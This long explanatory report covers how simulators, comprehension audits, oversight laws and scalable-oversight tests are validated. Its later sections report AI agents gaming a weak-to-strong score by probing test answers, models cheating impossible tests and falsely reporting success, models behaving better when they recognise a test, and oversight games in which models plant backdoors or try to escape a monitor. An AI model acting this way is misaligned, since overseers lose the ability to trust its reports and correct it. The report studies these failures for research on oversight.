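Another test uses the output of a physics-based simulation as a stand-in for the real world, including its future. Researchers withhold the warmest scenarios during training and check whether the AI model predicts them. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that models which add local detail to climate projections can underestimate future change if they trained only on historical conditions. Including warmer climates in their training helps.

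This test can reveal a failure to extrapolate, but a model that passes has only matched another simulator. If that simulator treats clouds wrongly, the AI model may learn the same error. Nobody can compare the physics-based simulator with the climate of 2060 either, but energy will still be conserved then, and critics can already examine how the simulator treats clouds. Being able to read a simulator's assumptions therefore matters more for climate than for next week's weather.

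### Generated worlds

Cars in a generated street should brake, skid and collide as real cars do, even though the street does not have to match any real one. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 40 simple experiments. Each model received a starting picture and a description of what should happen, and software then measured how the objects moved in the video.

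The measurements use ratios, so the software doesn't need to know how large or fast anything is supposed to be. A ball thrown at 45 degrees, for example, should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels, however strong gravity is. A pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. For pendulums, the benchmark calculates the error

e = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|,

where T is the time for one swing and L the length, and turns it into a score of 1 / (1 + e/0.2). If the longer pendulum takes only 1.5 times as long, the error is about 0.44 and the score 0.31 out of 1.

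Physical measurements make up 85% of the final score. The rest depends on whether objects stay visible and continuous, and a video that does badly on this gets no credit for its physics. The three best models had these scores out of 100:

| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Light reflecting from a surface | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
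| Droplets merging without losing volume | 58.3 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| Object in free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of all 40 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

Every free-fall video passed the check for continuity, yet the eight models averaged only 26.6 on the free-fall experiment. The objects looked fine but accelerated wrongly. To check the measuring software, Gao and colleagues ran it on 480 animations drawn from the equations, which averaged 97.5. This result supports the software's measurements in clean scenes, but tracking objects in a messy generated video is harder.

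Asking another model to watch the video is a poor substitute for measuring it. According to *Principia* (2026), models that interpret images are no better at detecting physical inconsistencies than video generators are at avoiding them.

Conservation laws provide a check on more complicated scenes. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) estimates the real sizes and speeds of vehicles in generated crashes and checks their momentum and energy. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second hits an identical parked car and the two stick together. Just after the impact, both should move at 10 metres per second. If they move at 15, the crash has created momentum from nothing. But a generated world can pass this check and still be inaccurate. A car whose brakes work twice as well as real ones breaks no conservation law, because the road can absorb the extra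 force.

Developers can find that kind of fault by replaying recorded events. They give the simulator the first seconds of a real drive and the driver's later steering and braking, then compare the generated video with the rest of the recording. Gao and colleagues caution that scores from these comparisons depend on the quality of the recording and on how well the two videos line up. A recording also shows only what followed from the driver's actual actions. If the software under test brakes later than the driver did, the recording cannot show whether the pedestrian would have jumped out of the way.

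The most direct check is to run the same systems in the simulator and in the real world. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026) used real-robot trials for its comparisons. Suppose robot A succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones, while robot B succeeds in 80% and 70%. The simulator overestimates both robots and, more seriously, would lead a company relying on it to choose the worse one. A simulator that overestimated every robot by 20 percentage points would still rank them correctly.

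### Learning inside a faulty simulator

If a developer uses the same simulator to train a system and to approve it, a fault in the simulator affects both the training and the evidence for approval. Suppose pedestrians in a generated city always step back when a car comes close. Driving software trained there may learn that it doesn't need to brake, and it will then pass a safety test in the same city. Running more tests there would make the developer more confident without revealing the problem.

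An agent in training can also learn to exploit such faults, much as coding agents learn to exploit weak tests. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned simulator of the video game Doom. In one version, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for 2,086 of 2,100 time steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The agent had learned to rely on a wrong prediction, whereas in the example of the diamond in the vault, the simulator accurately predicted a misleading camera view.

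A simulator's good record before training is weak evidence that it will be accurate during training. Training an agent in effect searches for the simulator's errors, whereas a hurricane is unaffected by errors in its forecast. A simulator could be right in 99.9% of ordinary situations and still be useless if the agent learns to spend all its time in situations the simulator gets wrong. Developers therefore have to validate the simulator again in the situations that the trained agent brings about.

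Developers can make a simulator's faults harder for an agent to exploit. When Ha and Schmidhuber made their simulator more random, their agent survived for only 918 steps in the simulator but 1,092 in the actual game. A developer could instead test the agent in a second simulator, preferably one built on written equations, because it is likely to have different faults.

Developers use simulators most for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, so they have the least real-world evidence for checking those simulations. They can put a dummy in front of a car on a closed track and compare the car's stopping distance with the simulated one, but they cannot stage every way that a child might run into the road.

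## Can organisations and laws require people to understand what they approve?

Proof checkers, watermark detectors and validation tests examine an output, so a good result doesn't show whether anyone in charge understands what they approved. Regulators in some professions test the person instead. In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor operators must pass an examination to get a licence. A company, conference or government could similarly refuse AI-written work until somebody can explain it.

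### The comprehension audit

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose a comprehension audit, a test in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to an independent auditor. They designed it for companies that use AI to build new AI systems.

An audit covers one "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution can include hundreds of commits or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

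The auditors work inside the company for months and can see its code, plans and records. They pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of cursory review. They study a contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and follow up on weak answers.

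Team members may use AI to find and display material during the meeting, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say which answers rest on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit grades what they understood at the time. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of understanding:

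| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the software, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity |
| Why a trained model behaves as it does | No more than is usual in the industry |

The last level is low because nobody can yet explain in detail why these models behave as they do. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues more generally that how much understanding is adequate depends on the person, the subject and the purpose. An engineer who changes how a model is trained should know which data the new method discards, but someone who only books the computers for the training need not.

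A team can pass, pass on condition that it closes a gap in a less important area, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then pause work on the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has caught up. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

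A team can pass even if its work has faults. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it can explain the system, including the part it put off. Errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures either. The company therefore still needs tests and reviewers to check whether the work is correct.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors cannot interview people about everything, so they need to know how many contributions to sample. If a share r of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − r. If the results are independent, n audits all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a chance d of finding at least one failure, that probability must be no more than 1 − d, which gives

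n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − r),

rounded up. For r = 25% and d = 99%, the result is −4.605 / −0.2877 = 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. For r = 5%, it is −4.605 / −0.0513 = 89.8, so they need 90.

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. That many audits would probably reveal a widespread breakdown in understanding at a company. But if all 17 passed, the auditors could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail.

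The formula also requires auditors to recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, they will detect a true failure rate of 25% as 12.5%, and they need 35 audits for the same 99% chance. When failures are rare, random sampling takes many audits, so the auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as the falling rate of human comments that Bodkin and colleagues measured on GitHub.

### Objections to the audit

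A team might cram before the audit meeting. Short notice limits this, and auditors can check answers against records from when the team did the work. Cramming would at least mean that someone understands the audited contribution, but it would make the result poor evidence of whether anyone understands the contributions that weren't audited.

The audit could also make scapegoats of engineers whose managers gave them more AI output than anyone could follow. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team is collectively responsible, that an executive has to fix the problem, and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. But a failed audit can delay a release, and colleagues may still blame the person who couldn't answer.

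Auditors may have a conflict of interest if they depend on the company they audit for money or access. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law that requires outside audits and prevents companies from choosing their auditors. A review board would also supervise the auditors. For now, few organisations have the expertise to do these audits, and they mostly rely on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, so the researchers accept that the auditors' independence is in doubt.

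Competition gives companies a reason to weaken the audits over time, since a rival that skips them can release sooner. Publishing the results would make this easier to notice, but Bodkin and colleagues think binding rules for all competitors would be the best protection.

No company has piloted the audit. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the company's time. The auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, and their grades should agree at least 90% of the time. If they found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed gaps. It would still show how much time audits take and whether auditors agree.

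There is some older evidence that audits could change behaviour. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Engineers who know they might have to explain their work may therefore study it more carefully, even if no auditor ever asks them to explain it.

### A minimum level of understanding

The audit builds on an idea in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026). They suggest there is a "cognitive integrity threshold", a level of understanding below which oversight is only nominal. As people hand over more work to AI, they may drop below it while continuing to approve things as before. Lin, Ge and colleagues propose regularly testing people's understanding without AI, and institutions would have to act if people fell short.

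According to Bodkin and colleagues, this proposal does not specify how to apply the threshold at a leading AI company or what should stop when people fail. The audit addresses both points with grades and a pause, although its pass mark is a judgement. To test whether the pass mark is set correctly, researchers could compare how many faults later appear in the work of teams that barely passed and teams that barely failed.

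### Outside auditors at AI companies

According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies made in September.

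Neither December requirement tests understanding. An auditor could confirm that a company followed every safety procedure without asking any engineer to explain a change. The January standards could add such a test. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing what people understand. Both companies are already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers whether management processes exist, not what staff know.

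Still, the access would remove one practical obstacle, because a comprehension auditor needs much the same code, records and contact with staff.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to requiring understanding. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or stop the system. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and some systems used in areas such as justice and education.

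The article requires overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, but not every output. A teacher could know that a grading system handles unusual essays badly without knowing why it gave a particular essay a low mark. Bodkin and colleagues add that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not require an examination like the one reactor operators take.

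Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026). The EU postponed them in June. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Act's rules on marking AI-generated media are already in force.

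In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people often cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies then give false reassurance about flawed systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues cite Green's work and agree that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. Overseers can also make results worse by overruling a system that was right. Gaube and colleagues would therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. An overseer who understood a system perfectly could still fail this standard because they had no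 time to step in.

They propose dividing the work. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist checks individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, developers watch for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. No single person needs all of these abilities. This only works if the hospital gives each of them enough time and information, and if somebody notices problems that no one's role covers.

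AI agents are a further problem for the law because they act over long periods with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine for a month. Claude lost money by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees steep discounts when they asked. Someone approving each sale might have found each discount reasonable and noticed the pattern too late. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Many agents also do not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover them.

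Mitchell and colleagues point out that people using an agent also have to grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee consequences while pursuing their own goal. Making one person legally responsible for all of this doesn't give them enough attention to do it.

### A conference that asks authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already trying out rules like these. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the field or the reasons for studying them, and that such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference.

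STOC 2027's *Call for Papers* limits each person to five submissions. The papers are public and name their authors, who must all be human. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the problem, the results and the main ideas of the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author speaking. AI may help with the slides but cannot give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

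The limit did not keep submissions down to earlier levels. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November, before the video deadline, its public list contained 1,665 papers. The list might have been even longer without the limit, and some authors may not have sent a video. If the 99 programme committee members divided up 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each, each member would need about seven hours to watch their share.

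A video is a weaker test than an audit because nobody can ask a follow-up question. An author could rehearse a script that a model wrote and never have to explain why an easier method fails. In another of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional examples, a team explains its overall design well and fails only on a follow-up question. STOC could hold short live interviews for only the papers it is about to accept, which would take far less time than interviewing everyone who submits.

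STOC describes its rules as experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. Authors learn its decisions in February 2027 and present their papers in June, when other researchers can question them in person.

Universities could apply a similar test when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty for hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain a proof at the blackboard. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could do this too, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about it.

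The limit of three papers resembles existing practice. Huiberts explains in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funders already judge researchers on a few selected papers. If a fourth paper adds nothing to an application, researchers have less reason to publish results they can't explain.

### What requiring understanding costs

If people must understand everything they approve, an organisation can't responsibly produce more than they have time to understand. Suppose five engineers can each spend 40 hours a month studying their agents' work, and a typical contribution takes ten hours to understand. The team can finish 20 contributions a month, whether its agents can produce 25 or 500. The audit pilot's estimate of 150 staff hours leaves out this study time, which is probably much larger because engineers have to be ready to explain every contribution the auditors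 might choose.

Bodkin and colleagues think the limit is justified for AI research. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, which says that no AI system should copy or improve itself unless people clearly agree to it and help. In their view, people cannot meaningfully agree to work they don't understand, and a fault in a trained model may be impossible to detect later. They would keep the requirement until someone makes a strong case that AI reviewers can safely replace human understanding. A failed audit also gives a company a definite reason to stop, whereas it is hard to say what percentage of AI-written code is too much.

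The case against requiring understanding is strongest where people can check the result another way. Among the results OpenAI released in October 2026 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The proof came with Lean code, which a computer can check. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by any human. A rule against publishing the proofs until someone understood them would have delayed a theorem that other researchers could already use. In medicine, a similar rule could lead to deaths if it delayed a treatment that had passed its trials because nobody could explain how a model had found it.

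A strict limit may also lead engineers under pressure to run agents on projects they do not report, although Bodkin and colleagues think the largest AI projects would be hard to hide because they need so much computing power. If only some companies accept the limit, the others may produce most of the AI systems while understanding them less.

People can understand more when work is written clearly or they have help reading it. A company held back by how much its people can understand has good reason to ask its AI agents for simpler programs and clearer documentation. AI can also help people read difficult work. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, yet found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model about one part of the proof, it assembled an answer from statements scattered throughout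 the paper.

Help of this kind can also leave people thinking they understand more than they do. An interview without AI can reveal this if the interviewer understands the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

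## How would anyone know that an oversight method works?

To measure how many wrong outputs an oversight method lets through, researchers need outputs that they already know to be wrong. But people need scalable oversight most for outputs that nobody can judge. If an AI reviewer approves a million-line program that no person can follow, researchers have no known correct answer to compare with its verdict. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point and raises the practical question of how an overseer should respond when a system trained with such a method appears to misbehave. The system may be wrong, or it may be right for reasons the overseer can't follow.

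A flaw in a program may stay hidden for years, so researchers test oversight methods on substitute tasks where somebody knows the answer.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on a model "sandwiched" between two groups of people: non-experts, who are less capable than the model at some task, and experts, who are more capable. The non-experts use the method to try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from the experts, who grade the answers only at the end. If the grades are poor, researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt, because the overseers of a more capable system would have no experts to correct them.

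Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022 with about the simplest method possible. People chatted with a language model and then answered multiple-choice questions themselves. One task used exam questions, many on specialist subjects. The other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes allowed per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

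| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they were overconfident. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

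The experiment was also easier than the situation it was meant to imitate. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task because their scores without help, 84% on one task and 89% on the other, were too high for non-experts. This is reasonable in a sandwiching test, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

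As models overtake experts, researchers have fewer tasks left for this kind of test. They can create an artificial gap by withholding information from the judge, as in the debate experiments that hid the story from the judge. However, a judge who hasn't seen a document may make different mistakes from one who has read it and can't understand it.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

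A small model can also stand in for the human overseer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and used its score as the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

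(student's score − small model's score) / (ceiling − small model's score).

If the small supervisor model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does only as well as its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

A student can outperform its supervisor because its earlier training may have already taught it how to do the task. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do. But the student could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, much as a reporter in the vault problem could learn to answer with what a person would believe.

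Burns and colleagues used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. The researchers also tried encouraging the student during training to trust its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This helped most when the gap was widest, raising the share typically recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which ChatGPT replies people prefer, as the reward model in RLHF does, students usually recovered only about 10%.

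Students also began to copy their supervisors' errors if training went on too long. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment. A developer supervising a model on work that nobody can judge would not have those answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to have AI agents find better methods. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The supervisor and student were small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively.

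The agents also gamed the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On programming problems, agents simply ran the code. The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts, and some also worked on data they had set aside to expose such tricks.

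Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the 0.97 may still be too high because the agents chose their methods by looking at the test scores. The results on new tasks are more informative. The best method, with no further changes to the method itself, reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The company thinks it may have applied the method badly, since it tried only one idea with a simple way of reading the model's preferences. The study shows that agents can improve a score quickly when someone has the correct answers, but it does not yet show that their methods work on the models companies sell.

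Burns and colleagues give two reasons why even an honestly measured PGR could be too optimistic about people supervising much more capable models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 was also trained on human answers to many similar questions in pretraining. A model that knows more than any person will have learned some things without human answers to train on, and that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

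### Planted faults

Companies can also test their own reviewers with planted faults, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose a company plants 300 serious faults among its code changes, and its reviewers catch all of them. Reviewers who missed 1% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a method catches every planted fault, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of planted faults.

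Suppose that the company's agents write 100,000 changes a day and that 2,000 of those changes (2%) have serious flaws. A miss rate of 1% would let 20 flaws through every day, or more than 7,000 a year. To be equally confident that no more than one a day gets through, the company would have to plant 6,000 faults and catch every one. If reviewers missed one of the original 300, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise to about 1.6%, or 32 flaws a day.

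A reviewer who rejected everything would also catch all 300 faults, so the company has to measure false alarms too. With 98,000 sound changes a day, a 1% false alarm rate would lead to 980 needless investigations daily.

These figures hold only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 real flaws resemble the planted ones, but the other 200 are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and reviewers miss half of those. Then 100 serious flaws get through each day, in addition to any of the familiar kind that reviewers miss. Planting thousands more familiar faults would make the company more confident but would not reveal these 100 misses.

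People planted the bugs that OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, so each was one that a person could think of. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose having an AI system try to get past a company's oversight. In an isolated copy of the company's working environment, the system would follow instructions to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results, and the company would count the attempts it caught. A capable model might plant faults that no person would think of, and people could still confirm a fault in a program if the model supplied an input that triggered it. Chan and colleagues caution that the artificial setting may change how the model behaves. The test also doesn't show whether the model would try any of this without instructions.

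### Ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

A planted-fault test measures one reviewer against one set of faults. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. It treats oversight as a game, played by many pairs of language models, in which a Guard oversees a Houdini that tries to get past it.

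The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. In each game, every model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena and fitted a line to show how much skill in the game improved with general ability.

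They then estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the system's *general* rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers used whichever number of steps gave the highest overall chance of success.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
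|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play would almost never win the others.

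These percentages are poor estimates of how often real oversight would fail. The hidden functions were often obvious to people, and in the wargames another language model decided what happened and who won. The models were also following instructions, and a model that plays an escaping AI well in a story might not be able to escape in reality.

It is more useful to know how success changed with ability. Stronger models were better judges of debates but no more persuasive as debaters, so a more capable judge would help. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than auditors because more of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to spot. If later models also learned to hide their backdoors better, a line fitted to these results would overestimate the auditors' chances.

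### Looking back at what review missed

Measuring oversight on real work avoids the question of whether a test was realistic. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and follow what happens to them. For each one, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it got and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. Anthropic did a limited version of this when it checked an AI reviewer against the bugs behind past incidents.

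Companies probably review risky changes most thoroughly, so thoroughly reviewed changes might have more defects than others even if review works well. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which of its less critical changes get a thorough review. Chan and colleagues also warn that the later checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors, and people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis.

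Delay is a harder problem to solve. Suppose that by the end of June a company has found 40 faults in its January changes and 10 in its June changes. Review may have improved, or the June faults may not have had time to cause trouble. To compare the two months fairly, the company could count the faults found within 90 days of each change, but then it has to wait until late September. By then it may have replaced both the model that wrote the code and the one that reviewed it. Bodkin and colleagues object that measures like this come too late and do not specify the defect rate at which a company should stop.

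### Does the evidence carry over to more capable systems?

The best argument that an oversight method works relies on small steps. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, then argue against relying on it. People first establish that one AI system is trustworthy. That system then helps them assess a slightly more capable one, which helps assess the next. No overseer has to assess a system far more capable than itself, so evidence from one system only has to hold for a slightly more capable one.

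Some experiments suggest that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one better when the gap between them is small. On an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Burns and colleagues recovered more of the gap on chess puzzles when they trained two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent.

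However, when Burns and colleagues used intermediate models, results improved only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Each added step also raises the risk of failure. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is only about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, make a strong case against extrapolating from work that people can check to work they can't. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe, and argue that it could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss, so a method could do well on checkable work and much worse on the rest. Models also behave worse on some tasks they can't do. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus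 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

Many favourable results may be only weak evidence that an oversight method works if the tests share a blind spot, just as two AI reviewers can share one. Tests designed by AI agents may share more assumptions than tests designed by different people, because the agents have the same weights and training data.

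In most sciences, researchers eventually correct mistakes like these. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error. Later training could also undo an improvement that researchers had measured correctly. In an August 2026 study of AI agents that reduced misbehaviour in other models, Anthropic said it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

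Extrapolation is even harder when models recognise a test. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, took a tempting shortcut far less often when told that it was in a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a much less obvious clue, in which an AI agent saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can read the name. An overseer might then credit the oversight method for good behaviour that will not continue in ordinary use. More capable systems may be better at spotting tests, so the results could look better while becoming less reliable.

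Records of real work are less vulnerable to this, because the system has no test to recognise. They could also make the small steps much safer if companies waited for evidence from each step before taking the next. But if serious faults take a year to surface and a company releases a new model every three months, it will have released four more models before it learns whether its oversight of the first one worked.
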